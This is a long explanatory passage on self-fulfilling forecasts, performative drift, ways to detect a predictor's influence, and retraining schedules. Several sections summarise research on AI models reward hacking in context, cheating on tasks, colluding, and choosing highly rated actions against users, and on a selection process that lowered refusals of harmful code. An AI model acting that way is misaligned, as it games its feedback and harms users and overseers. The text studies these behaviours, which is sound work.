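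The shop formula has only one such answer, but other situations have several. Suppose a widely trusted model forecasts whether a bank will fail this month. If it publishes a figure below 20%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it publishes 20% or more, they withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Forecasts of 10% and 95% are then both correct, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that leaves the bank likely to survive. The 95% forecast even has the better expected Brier score, 0.0475 against 0.09, because failure is then close to certain.

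Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this problem to economists in the 1950s, citing Grunberg and Modigliani's work on prices and Simon's on election forecasts. A self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome's probability changes continuously with the forecast. A plot of the resulting probability against the published one, both from 0 to 1, is then an unbroken curve across a square, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. If the probability jumps, there may be no such point. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a traffic jam above 50%, the actual chance might be 10% after those forecasts and 80% after lower ones, so every forecast is wrong.

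*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for using language models safely as predictors, assumes that the model is "myopic". A myopic model picks each output because it is the best prediction, never to make later predictions easier. This assumption rules out a model that seizes computers to improve its future forecasts, but not the 95% answer about the bank, which is a good prediction taken by itself.

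A model can adapt to its own influence even if it doesn't represent itself. Suppose it knows nothing about its own forecasts but knows that depositors follow some other forecaster that is nearly always right. To predict whether a bank will collapse this month, the model imagines how the month might go. It finds it implausible that the forecaster gives 10% and the bank collapses, or gives 95% and nothing happens. It revises the story until forecast and outcome agree, and ends up with one of the same two answers, a low forecast and no collapse or a high forecast and a collapse. This isn't certain to happen, since fixing one part of the story can spoil another, but the consistent stories will be among the most plausible.

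Ordinary scoring can't reveal the problem. *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (BMJ, 2021) explains that doctors normally learn from mismatches between a prognosis and what happened, but a self-fulfilling prognosis never produces a mismatch. A better test is to give the frozen model the same question twice, stating once that the forecast will be public and once that it will stay sealed until the outcome is known. In the shop example, a model that allows for its own effect would answer about 56% and 45%, respectively. The gap shows how much influence the model predicts its forecast will have, but not whether that prediction is right.

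The natural safeguard is to ask for the forecast on the assumption that nobody acts on it or on any other influential forecast. The developer can separately ask what would happen if people took a particular action. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a language model's forecast depends on what kind of world would make the stated condition likely. If the condition is that nobody reads a famous forecasting service, the model might forecast a world in which the service has collapsed in a scandal. The developer should therefore check these answers against withheld forecasts, where the condition really holds.

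Considering who will read the forecast also helps. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that self-fulfilling effects are strongest when the audience also decides the outcome, as when traders watch market expectations of interest rates. Showing the bank forecast only to a regulator would remove the panic, although the regulator may act on it too.

### Results of earlier forecasts in the prompt or memory

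Developers can keep a frozen model current by putting recently resolved cases in its prompt. If the shop service does this while publishing its forecasts, those cases will reflect the effects of stockpiling. The forecasts will then climb from 30% to about 56% without any change to the weights, in the same steps as under batch retraining, but the climb can take only weeks.

So far the model has only copied a shifted outcome, but it can also learn to repeat whatever led to a good result. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on models that write code, cites Pan and colleagues (2024) for the idea and notes that the behaviour needs no change to the model's parameters. Its tests gave models incorrect feedback on their programs, and even recent models often followed it.

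In an early experiment from *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues gave OpenAI models tasks that the models could pass only by cheating. On one task, GPT-4o mini never found the way to cheat in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did in 2% of runs when it could see its earlier attempts and their scores and reflect on them. Stronger models reached rates of up to 97%. We can infer little about ordinary tasks from these rates, because honest work could never earn a high score, but the experiment shows that feedback in the prompt can lead a model to behaviour that testing without feedback would miss.

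In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how memory of past ratings affects a model's choices. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings, and gave seven models a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned high ratings before, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the memory, none of the models did. Telling the models to use the memories only as a reference cut the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the histories to make the wrong action look successful, so the rates don't measure how often real histories mislead a model.

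They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The model behaved steadily until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 its behaviour had collapsed, because it had learned that refunds bring good ratings.

A forecaster can also pick up bad habits from easy successes. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed models up to five easy maths problems and the rewards for their answers, then gave them hard ones. Using a tool carried a larger penalty than reasoning without it. Three versions of a small Qwen model used the tool on 45–59% of hard problems with no history and on 17–29% after five easy ones, and their accuracy fell by 4.5 to 14 percentage points. By analogy, a forecaster that has just done well on easy questions without searching might stop searching on hard ones.

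In these tests the model's actions earned a rating without changing events. Another experiment by Han and colleagues comes closer to a forecast that makes itself true. Eight copies of a model each chose whether to collude, and collusion was rewarded only if enough of them joined in. When the threshold was two or four, early successes led to more collusion over three rounds. When it was six or eight, early failures led to less. The group's earlier choices made it more likely to repeat them, and those repeated choices in turn determined whether collusion succeeded.

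A developer can measure the effect of memory by running a second copy of the same frozen model without it. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. These assistants completed 47.2% of the later tasks, against 35.7% for their unchanged copies, but failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, against none for the copies. The copies had no failures partly because the benchmark searched for tasks where only the changing assistant failed. Across every version of the tasks that the search tried, the changing assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones in 833 of 3,435 (24%). Even that comparison may favour the unchanged assistants, because the search was steered towards failures by the changing ones.

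Comparing a forecaster that has memory with a copy that has none would mix the effect of useful learning with the effect of the forecaster's own influence. A better comparison is between two copies, one with a memory of published forecasts and the other with a memory of withheld ones. In the shop example, the first memory would suggest 51% and the second 45%, and the difference is due to publication.

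Removing the model's own forecasts from whatever it retrieves, including news stories that quote them, can keep the model from treating an earlier forecast as independent evidence. But it doesn't remove the effects of people's reactions to those forecasts. If the developer deletes every forecast from the shop service's records, the records still have 51 shortages per hundred warnings. To remove that effect as well, the examples in the prompt have to come from withheld cases.

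Notes need the same care as examples. Chang and colleagues have the model revise its notes weekly, going over the resolved cases several times to filter out lessons from one-off events. Stockpiling after every warning isn't a one-off event, so the filter would probably keep lessons drawn from it. Chang and colleagues also found that notes written with one model helped another, so replacing the model may not remove a bad lesson.

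In *ForecastGym*, Gemini 3.8 Flash's last forecasts had a worse Brier score without any memory (0.230) than with notes (0.218). Its forecasts also moved almost twice as far between updates when it had no memory. Removing only the model's own forecasts from memory should do less harm, though nobody appears to have measured this.

### Choosing between frozen versions by live score

Suppose a developer runs several frozen versions, each on its own share of the questions, and keeps whichever has the best Brier score. The versions could differ in their weights, prompts or recalibration formulas. None of them learns from outcomes, but outcomes affect which one the developer keeps.

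*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a simple formula for a forecast that pulls the outcome towards itself:

actual chance = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original chance

Here α is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. If an event originally has a 30% chance, an honest forecast leaves it there and scores 0.21 on average. A lower forecast pulls the chance further from 50%, which makes the event easier to predict. The table gives the forecast with the best average score and the number of cases each version needs before the developer can reliably detect its advantage over the honest forecast. The case counts use the sample-size formula from earlier.

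| Strength of pull (α) | Best-scoring forecast | Actual chance | Brier score | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28.9% | 29.9% | 0.2099 | About 45 million |
| 0.2 | 23.3% | 28.7% | 0.2073 | About 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 15% | 0.1500 | About 350 |

Any influence a prediction has on its outcome rewards some dishonesty, but if the influence is weak, the reward is too small to detect in a service with a few thousand questions. It could be detectable on an advertising platform with billions of examples.

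This can happen without any developer intending it. For example, setting the exponent b in the recalibration formula to 1.4 turns a 30% forecast into about 23%. If a developer tries several values of b on live questions and the pull is 0.2, the value with the best score will tend to be near 1.4. Fitting b to old records wouldn't reward influence on outcomes, because changing b can't change past outcomes.

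A version that wins only when people can see its forecasts is probably winning through influence. With a pull of 0.2, the version that answers 23.3% beats the honest one when both publish their forecasts, 0.207 to 0.210. When both withhold them, the event stays at 30% and the 23.3% version loses, 0.214 to 0.210. Choosing between versions by their scores on withheld forecasts guards against this problem. A long record of live accuracy isn't a substitute. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that such a record counts in a predictor's favor even when nobody knows why it succeeds.

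The nearest experiment is a simulated news recommender with 20 learners, which Krueger and colleagues ran after their small test of selection. Adding selection made its predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At the same accuracy, selection caused extra change only once accuracy passed 60%, so tests with weak learners may miss the problem. The learners also kept training between rounds of selection, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selecting between frozen versions. Nobody appears to have published a test that does so on a live forecaster.

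Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that a learner wouldn't benefit from changes it had made itself. This mostly worked in the small tests but failed in the recommender, so shuffling versions between groups of users may not remove the reward for influence.

Selecting a system by its score can also change behavior that the score doesn't measure. Shao and colleagues used an automatic search to find the best way to combine a frozen model's answers to coding problems. The method it selected generated three answers and merged them. The system's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the merging step favored more detailed answers.

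### Whether these channels are too weak to matter

Selection is mostly a much weaker way to adapt than training on outcomes, where every case can adjust millions of weights. Choosing the best of five versions once a month passes on at most as much information as 28 yes/no answers a year, and the choice is limited to versions that somebody has built. Memory is easier to undo than training, because a developer can read, edit or delete it. In the experiments by McKee-Reid and colleagues, feedback in the prompt alone never produced the most extreme cheating, which appeared only rarely even after fine-tuning on successful attempts.

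The reply is less convincing for memory, which can act faster than training. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) explains that developers like memory because retraining a language model after every session costs too much, while a new note is available in the next session. One refund was enough to change the simulated service agent. In the shop example, a predictor with 40 recent cases in its prompt picks up the full effect of stockpiling, since copying a rate takes very little capacity.

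Self-fulfilling answers depend on how well the model predicts its audience's reactions and how many people act on its forecasts. They don't depend on feedback, so the comparison with gradient training isn't relevant. A more capable frozen model could therefore be more prone to them than a weaker one that its developer retrains every day.

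## Telling outside drift from drift the predictor caused

The same record of outcomes can call for opposite remedies, depending on what caused the change. In the shop example, the frozen service published 30% after every late delivery, and shortages followed 51% of them. At least three different situations would produce that record:

| Shortage rate if the service published nothing | Effect of publishing a forecast p | Rate while it publishes 30% | Forecast after many rounds of retraining |
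|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | None | 51% | 51% |
| 45% | Adds 0.2 × p | 51% | 56.25% |
| 30% | Adds 0.7 × p | 51% | 100% |

In the first row, outside conditions changed on their own, and one round of retraining corrects the forecast. In the last row, nothing outside the service has changed since the training year, and a 30% forecast would still be exactly right if nobody saw it. Retraining raises the forecast to 51%, stockpiling raises the shortage rate to 65.7%, and further rounds raise both until the service always predicts a shortage and one always occurs. A developer in that position should reduce the forecast's influence, for example by showing it only to shopkeepers, before considering retraining.

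Real cases usually mix the two causes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data at time t as

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) × D(θ) + α_t × P_t

Here θ is the deployed model, D(θ) is the data that people produce in reaction to it, P_t is the data that outside forces produce, and α_t is the outside share, from 0 to 1. Under their assumptions, each retraining multiplies the distance between the model and the current stable point by at most a fixed factor. For a single forecast judged by the Brier score, this factor is the number of points the outcome rate moves when the forecast moves by one point, which is 0.2 in the second row of the table and 0.7 in the third. If the factor is 1 or more, their guarantee no longer holds and retraining may never settle.

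Outside drift moves the stable point. Retraining therefore tracks outside changes well when they are slow and badly when they are fast and erratic. But it always moves toward the stable point, which in the third row is 70 points above the rate without a forecast. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) similarly argues that incremental learning, a form of online training, may not work when the model's own predictions cause the drift.

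### Why an ordinary drift detector can't find the cause

Drift detectors compare older data with newer data, which can reveal a change but not whether the predictor caused it. ADWIN, a widely used detector, keeps a window of recent values and tests whether the averages of its older and newer parts differ. DDM, another common detector, tracks a model's error rate and raises an alarm when the rate rises past a statistical threshold.

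The form of the drift doesn't show its cause either. Fybish and Susnjak describe a system that sorts arriving patients by urgency and so changes which patients come to the hospital, which is a change in the inputs. A readmission forecast that triggers follow-up care instead changes the link between inputs and outcomes. Outside drift can take both forms too.

A drift alarm can go off even when nobody's behaviour has changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the system that prepares the data. To invent an example, a till might start counting boxes instead of single items. Lenders learn about repayment only for loans they approved, so if a new model approves different people, the repayment data change even if no borrower behaves differently.

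Gower-Winter and colleagues tried both detectors on artificial data in which each matching prediction made similar cases more common. DDM missed this drift in every test. It reacts only to rising errors, and a forecast that makes itself true can leave the error rate flat or lower it. ADWIN, which monitored the cases, detected the drift at all but the weakest strength when paired with a model that followed a fixed rule. It also did better than the researchers' own method. But ADWIN is designed to react to outside drift too, so its alarm gives a developer no particular reason to suspect the predictor.

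The opposite error, taking a lack of drift to mean that the predictor has no influence, is probably more dangerous. At a stable point the drift stops but the influence continues. If the shop service settles at 56.25% and supply chains stay as they are, its records will look the same month after month and a detector that looks for change will find none, even though stockpiling still causes more than 11 of every 56 shortages.

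### Locating the change among the causes

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, September 2026) sorts drift by what changed in the process that generates the data. It describes that process as a set of equations, each giving one variable's value from its direct causes plus some noise. Drift is a change in one or more of these equations, and the paper names five types. The table applies them to the shops and gives the effect each had in the paper's simulations.

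| Type | What changes | Invented example | Change in the inputs | Change in the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | How often a root cause occurs | Storms delay more lorries | Yes | Yes |
| Endogenous | How one variable depends on its causes | A supplier starts reporting delays later | Yes | Yes |
| Confounder | A cause shared by the evidence and the outcome | Ports become congested, which delays lorries and empties shelves | Yes | Yes |
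| Target | How the outcome depends on its causes | Shops keep smaller reserves | None | Yes |
| Structural | Which variables cause which | A new tax begins to affect demand | Varies | Varies |

Their "endogenous" drift has nothing to do with the predictor, although Lee and Zrnic use the same word for drift that a model causes.

Barboza and colleagues generated streams of 20,000 cases with a change every 2,000. They compared the inputs in each window of 200 cases with the original inputs, and compared a simple model fitted to each window with one fitted to the original data. Three of the five types of change affected both measures, so a developer who has only these measures can't tell those three apart. Accuracy is no better a guide, because a changed link sometimes caused little loss of accuracy when the inputs included a consequence of the outcome. In the shops, complaints about empty shelves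 would be such an input.

The taxonomy has no type for drift that the predictor caused, but a developer can add the published forecast as one more variable. Launching the service gives shortages a new cause, which is structural drift, and retraining it changes how the forecast depends on the evidence, which is endogenous drift. If the records leave out the forecast, the launch looks like target drift, because late deliveries are as common as before but shortages follow them more often. The records would look the same if shops had cut their reserves instead. So the developer should store every published forecast with its evidence and outcome, which takes little work and makes most of the methods below possible.

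Barboza and colleagues accept that distinct patterns in simulated data don't guarantee that anyone can identify the cause from observation alone. They suggest intervening or using instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only by shifting the suspected cause. For a predictor, the natural intervention is to change what it publishes.

### CheckerBoard detection

Gower-Winter and colleagues introduced CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection in December 2024. The method replaces the model's predictions with a fixed alternating pattern. A lender could use it to test whether its decisions affect who applies.

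1. Split one input into blocks, for example low and high incomes. For a fixed number of cases, called a trial, predict "will repay" for everyone in one block and "won't repay" for everyone in the other, ignoring the model. Then swap the two predictions for the next trial, and keep swapping.
2. In each trial, compare the first 100 cases with the last 100. For each type of outcome, calculate how the share of correctly predicted cases changed and how the share of wrongly predicted cases changed.
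3. Collect these changes over all trials and test whether the two sets differ. The researchers use the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks, and count a result at the 1% significance level as a detection.

If approval encourages similar people to apply, good borrowers in the low-income block become more common while the lender approves that block, and this growth stops when the predictions swap. There is no reason to expect outside drift to follow the timing of the swaps.

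Gower-Winter and colleagues ran each setting 50 times on 100,000 generated cases, usually with trials of 1,000. They detected strong self-caused drift almost every time. In a version where predictions made matching cases rarer, the detection rate was 100% for strong drift, 50% for drift a tenth as strong and 4% for drift a hundredth as strong. With no self-caused drift, the method raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs. The researchers call this rate low, but a test at the 1% level should raise a false alarm in about 1% of runs, so a developer should treat a single detection as a reason to look further.

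The length of the trials is hard to choose because a trial has to be longer than people's reaction time and shorter than the gap between outside changes, and the developer may not know either. Longer trials give people more time to react, and the detection rate rose with trial length. But when sudden outside changes came more often than the predictions swapped, detection fell sharply. A group of cases that drifts from one block to the other during a trial can also look like self-caused drift or hide it.

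The method also needs control of most of the traffic. When the checkerboard made every prediction, it detected strong drift in all runs. Detection fell to 58% when a fixed-rule model made a quarter of the predictions, and to 4% when the model made half of them, because the model had already pushed the population close to a stable state with little drift left to detect. When the model instead guessed at random, and so caused no drift of its own, the method could give up about three quarters of the traffic before detection fell much. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with full control and gradually handing cases over to the model, so the test suits a system at launch better than one that has run for years.

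These results come from simulated drift, which the researchers added to three public datasets because no real dataset with known self-caused drift exists. The method worked well on water quality and loan applications but failed at every strength of simulated drift on credit-card fraud, where only 0.172% of transactions are fraudulent. Many forecasts concern rare events, so this is a serious limitation.

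In the shop example, the method would probably miss the stockpiling. Shoppers react to a warning within days, so the extra shortages would already be there in the first 100 cases of a trial, and the comparison with the last 100 would show no growth. The method is also expensive, because a lender would have to refuse good applicants and approve bad ones on most of its traffic. Withholding a forecast at least avoids publishing a false one.

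### Comparing published with withheld forecasts

The most direct test is to publish some forecasts, withhold the others and compare what happens.

1. When a case arrives, let the predictor make its forecast and record it.
2. Decide at random whether to publish it. Nobody should be able to choose, because staff might publish the worrying ones.
3. Record the outcome in the same way for both groups, ideally through someone who doesn't know which group a case is in.
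4. Compare the outcome rates.

In the shop example, the developer could measure the 51% and the 45% directly from the two groups, and so separate the 6 points caused by the forecast from the 15 points of outside drift without knowing the formula for stockpiling.

The difficulty is the number of cases. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level and 80% power, each group needs about

n = 2.8² × (r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

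where r₁ and r₂ are the two rates. With 51% and 45% this is 7.84 × (0.2499 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0036, or about 1,080 cases in each group. If stockpiling were half as strong, the rates would be 48% and 45%, and each group would need more than 4,300. Stronger influence is easier to detect. After one round of retraining the service publishes 51%, the rates are 55.2% and 45%, and about 370 cases in each group are enough.

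A busy service can withhold fewer than half its forecasts. If it withholds one in ten, it needs about 6,000 cases in total, 600 of them withheld. This takes longer than an even split. A service with 50 late deliveries a week would need more than two years instead of ten months.

The test fails if the groups affect each other. Suppose people who read a warning about rice also buy pasta, and the service has withheld its forecast for pasta. Pasta then runs out more often, and the difference between the groups understates the influence. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing or withholding forecasts for whole towns, but cases in the same town tend to have similar outcomes, so the test needs more of them. If each town supplies ten cases and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, each group needs roughly 1,570 cases, about 45% more than if the outcomes were independent.

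Readers who are used to warnings may also take a missing forecast to mean that supplies are safe, in which case the withheld group doesn't show what would happen if the service had never existed. The effect may also change over time as people learn to trust the forecasts more or to ignore them, so a developer who relies on the 6 points for years should keep withholding a small share of forecasts.

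### When nobody may withhold a forecast

Withholding predictions is sometimes wrong or illegal. A hospital can't keep warnings of a dangerous infection from the doctors of half its patients to find out how much the warnings matter. Even when every case must get a prediction, it is often still possible to treat cases differently in other ways. The table gives the number of late deliveries that several designs would need to detect the effect of stockpiling in the shop example, at the same 5% level and 80% power.

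| Design | What readers get | Cases needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold half | 30% or nothing | About 2,160 |
| Withhold one in ten | 30%, or nothing for a tenth of cases | About 6,000 |
| Run two versions | 30% or 51% | About 4,400 |
| Add small random changes | 25% or 35% | About 19,600 |
| Launch in stages | 30%, from different dates | About 8,000 |

In a two-version design, everyone gets a forecast, randomly assigned from either the frozen version or the retrained one. The shortage rates are then 51% and 55.2%, respectively. A 21-point difference in the forecast has produced a 4.2-point difference in shortages, so each point of forecast adds 0.2 points. The frozen version's 30% forecast therefore adds 6 points, which puts the rate without a forecast at 45%. This last step assumes the effect is linear all the way down to no forecast, which nobody has observed. The design is easiest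 to defend while it is still unclear which version is better.

**Small random changes.** Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed this method for search engines, where many models feed each other and nobody may know what the system would do with one of them switched off. They add a little random noise to each published prediction. Since the noise is unrelated to everything else, any link between today's noise and tomorrow's prediction must run through the effect of publishing. In the simplest case they fit

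tomorrow's prediction = prediction without feedback + β × today's published prediction

and estimate β by regressing tomorrow's predictions on the noise. The estimate gets more precise as the noise grows relative to the natural variation in predictions. The developer can also subtract what today's prediction already implies about tomorrow's, which removes some of that natural variation.

This method doesn't require the developer to wait for outcomes, but it can miss influence that never reaches the predictor's inputs. The frozen shop service reacts only to late deliveries, which stockpiling doesn't affect, so its later forecasts wouldn't respond to the noise. The developer should regress the shortages on the noise instead of the forecasts, and the figure in the table is calculated for that regression.

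Adding noise to predictions helps measure feedback but makes the predictions less accurate. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes this trade-off and adds that detecting feedback can expose "rogue" uses of a published signal. If nobody reacts, random changes of 5 points either way worsen the Brier score by 0.0025, a quarter of the loss from freezing the predictor in the January-to-July example. Doubling the changes to 10 points cuts the number of cases needed to about 4,900 but quadruples the loss in accuracy. In medicine, the objection is less to the average loss than to giving some doctors a number that the hospital has deliberately made worse.

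*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that randomness in a decision based on a forecast is enough to identify the forecast's effect, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision. For example, a hospital that can phone only half of the patients its model flags could draw lots among them. The forecasts stay the same, and the hospital still makes every call it can. The condition would fail if a doctor also read the risk score and treated the patient differently.

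### Using the date of publication

When access to the forecasts wasn't randomized, a developer can compare data from before and after people first saw them. A well-known example from finance is McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), which compares the returns on stock-market patterns before and after academics published them. If investors read about a pattern and trade on it, the pattern should weaken after publication.

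Comparing a market pattern before and after publication can mislead, because a pattern that researchers found by luck would fade even if nobody read about it. A careful comparison therefore separates out the period after the original study's data end and before anyone can read the study. A pattern that was only luck already weakens in that period, and readers can cause only the weakening that comes later. Trading may also have become cheaper around the time of publication, so it helps to compare many patterns with different publication dates.

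In the shop example, going by the launch date alone would wrongly credit the forecast with the whole 21-point rise, including the outside drift. Launching in stages separates the two. Some people get the forecast later, but nobody loses one they already had. Over the same year, regions that don't yet have the service go from 30% to 45%, and regions that do go from 30% to 51%. The 6-point difference is the forecast's effect, provided that supply chains would have worsened equally in both sets of regions. That condition fails if the developer launches first where shortages are growing fastest.

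We can also estimate how forecasts affect outcomes by comparing outcomes before and after each new version of a predictor is deployed. When the shop service's forecast moves from 30% to 51%, the shortage rate rises from 51% to 55.2%, which again gives 0.2 points per point of forecast. But if the underlying rate happens to rise by 2 points in the same weeks, the estimate becomes about 0.3. This method takes no extra work but relies on nothing else having changed, so it suits sudden, large updates and people who react quickly.

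### Inferring the effect from old records

Even if nobody has varied anything on purpose, the records may contain enough variation, but often they don't. The service published a 30% forecast after every late delivery, so no analysis of its records can separate the delivery's effect on shortages from the warning's. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem holds for fixed prediction rules in general unless the developer adds assumptions. Besides randomness, they identify two conditions that can help.

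- **The predictor is more complicated than the world.** Suppose the outcome really depends on the evidence x in a straight line, as 2x + 0.5 × forecast, and the predictor uses a curve, x² + x. The outcomes then follow 2.5x + 0.5x². Only the forecast could have put the curve there, so its coefficient must be 0.5, and the rest follows.
- **The predictions come in steps.** A hospital may phone every patient whose predicted risk is above 5%. Patients at 4.9% and 5.1% are nearly identical, so a jump in readmissions at the line is probably the effect of the call.

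The first condition is fragile because, if the real relationship is also curved, the method attributes that curve to the forecast, and you can't detect the mistake from the same records. I would be wary of a conclusion that rests on this condition alone.

 A developer should at least check it against one of the designs above.

The second condition is sturdier, and it suits a hospital that isn't allowed to withhold care, because no patient's care changes. But it measures the effect only for patients near the line. To detect a fall in readmissions from 5% to 3%, the hospital needs about 1,500 patients on each side. If one patient in fifty falls just above the line and one in fifty just below it, the hospital needs records for about 75,000 patients. The comparison also fails if staff raise a score over the line to get someone a call.

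Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US census data with simulated effects of predictions on outcomes. They trained a model on the evidence together with the recorded predictions, then used it to forecast outcomes under a different predictor. When the old predictions contained noise, came from a more complicated model or took only discrete values, this worked about as well as training on data collected under the new predictor. When the old predictor was a fixed linear rule, adding its predictions made the forecasts worse than leaving them out, so it is risky to add old predictions as an input without checking these conditions.

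Their method also assumes that forecasts don't change which cases arrive and that one person's forecast doesn't affect another person's outcome. Stockpiling violates the second assumption whenever a warning about one product leads shoppers to buy up another.

If none of these methods is available, a developer can still narrow the possibilities. The shop's records show that the rate without a forecast plus 0.30 times the strength of the reaction equals 51%. If a survey of shoppers suggests the strength is between 0 and 0.3, the rate without a forecast is between 42% and 51%, and repeated retraining would end between 51% and 60%. That range is wide, but it rules out the runaway case in which the service ends up predicting a shortage every time.

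## Choosing how often to retrain

A developer who retrains in batches has to choose an interval. Long intervals leave an outdated model in use, and short ones increase the cost of training, testing and release.

### The square-root rule

Suppose a new model loses no money through inaccuracy on its first day, and the daily cost of its age then grows by a dollars every day. After t days, staleness costs a × t dollars a day. Each retraining costs c dollars, which should include the staff who check the new version as well as the computing. If the developer retrains every T days, staleness costs aT²/2 over the interval, so the average daily cost is

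c/T + aT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/a)

With a = $200 and c = $10,000, the best interval is 10 days, and each term comes to $1,000 a day. Raising a to $20,000 shortens the best interval to one day. Inventory managers use the same calculation to decide how much to order at a time.

A backtest measures the accuracy lost, and the developer then has to estimate what that loss costs. In the January-to-July example, freezing added 0.01 to the Brier score in about 180 days. If a model that much worse costs the business $36,000 a day, and the loss grew evenly, a is $36,000 / 180 = $200. The developer will usually have to guess the cost, but a bad guess may not raise the total much. Retraining every 5 days or every 20 days costs $2,500 a day, only 25% more than the best interval, and the developer would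 have to misjudge a or c by a factor of four to choose either.

The rule also works as a trigger. At the best interval, aT²/2 equals c, so the developer should retrain when the total staleness cost since the last update reaches the cost of an update. Waiting until a single day's staleness costs more than an update would be a mistake. In the first example, it would mean retraining every 50 days, at an average cost of $5,200 a day.

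All this assumes that the loss grows evenly. After a sudden change the loss jumps, and the developer should usually retrain as soon as there are enough new cases to learn from.

### How far back the training data should reach

Each retraining also requires choosing which data to train on. Old cases reflect conditions that have changed, but a model trained on only a few recent cases is inaccurate because a small sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

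In this example, the shop service with 50 late deliveries a week publishes nothing, and the shortage rate after a late delivery rises evenly from 30% to 45% over a year. The developer then estimates the current rate from the most recent cases. The table gives the typical error of that estimate in percentage points.

| Cases used | Error from chance | Error from old cases | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
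| 50 (one week) | 7.0 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| 530 (about ten weeks) | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 2,600 (the whole year) | 1.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

About 530 cases is the best choice here. Using the whole year is slightly worse than using one week.

The general version comes from the theory of learning drifting concepts, which Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, summarise. For a model trained on the latest w cases, the error beyond what is unavoidable is roughly

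√(d/w) + Δw

Here d measures the model's complexity. For a classifier it is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its possible rules can label in every combination. Δ is the most the distribution of cases can change from one case to the next. Ignoring constants, the best window is (d/Δ²)^(1/3) and the best achievable error is (dΔ)^(1/3). If drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles.

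Helmbold and Long began this line of work in 1991, and Long proved the cube-root result in 1998. No method can improve on that rate in general. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives the same cube-root dependence on the drift rate for linear classifiers trained on partly wrong labels.

The early methods needed to know Δ in advance, which developers rarely do. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) gave an error bound for drift rates that vary arbitrarily and are not known beforehand. Mazzetto and Upfal's method finds a window without estimating the drift:

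1. Start with the latest case.
2. Compare the latest r cases with the latest 2r, by checking how differently the two sets would score any rule the model could learn.
3. If chance could explain the difference, double r and compare again.
4. Otherwise stop, and train on the latest r cases.

One method chooses a training window that is provably as good as the best one, up to a constant factor. That factor could be large in practice, and the proof assumes that cases are independent. A developer can find a similar window by backtesting several.

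### Fixed schedules and drift triggers

A drift trigger retrains when a detector raises an alarm, which seems better than retraining on a calendar. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two in 3,933 simulated runs. Each run had a fixed allowance of retrainings and a delay before a new version went into use. One policy retrained at regular intervals, another when recent errors passed a threshold, and a third when the ADWIN detector raised an alarm.

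Models frozen between retrainings were more accurate when retrained on a regular schedule than when retrained by triggers, under both sudden and gradual drift. On artificial data, the schedule's advantage was 8.6 points after a sudden change and 9.8 to 16 points after a gradual one, and on network-intrusion records it was as much as 27 points. Triggers led to higher accuracy only when the data switched back and forth between two states.

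The error threshold used up most of its allowed retrainings on random fluctuations before the drift began, while ADWIN often missed gradual drift and left retrainings unused. Drift alarms can also be misleading. In a large dataset of card payments, the distributions of 190 of the 428 inputs had shifted, but the model didn't get consistently worse.

The delay can also cause scheduled retrainings to be skipped. In one setting, retraining was scheduled every 500 cases, but a new version took 520 cases to train and deploy. Dasari's simulator doesn't start a retraining while another is running, so it skipped about half of them.

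When the model also updated itself after every case, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining in 54 comparisons. But the model was a simple linear one that received every outcome immediately, and most forecasters have to wait for outcomes. The preprint also has only one author, and each sudden or gradual drift began halfway through the run, which favors a schedule that reserves half its retrainings for the second half.

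### Methods that weigh the cost

A drift detector doesn't measure the resources that retraining uses. Žliobaitė and colleagues asked in 2015 when an update is worth the resources it takes, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) builds on their work by adding two responses that use fewer resources, alerting staff and going back to an earlier version.

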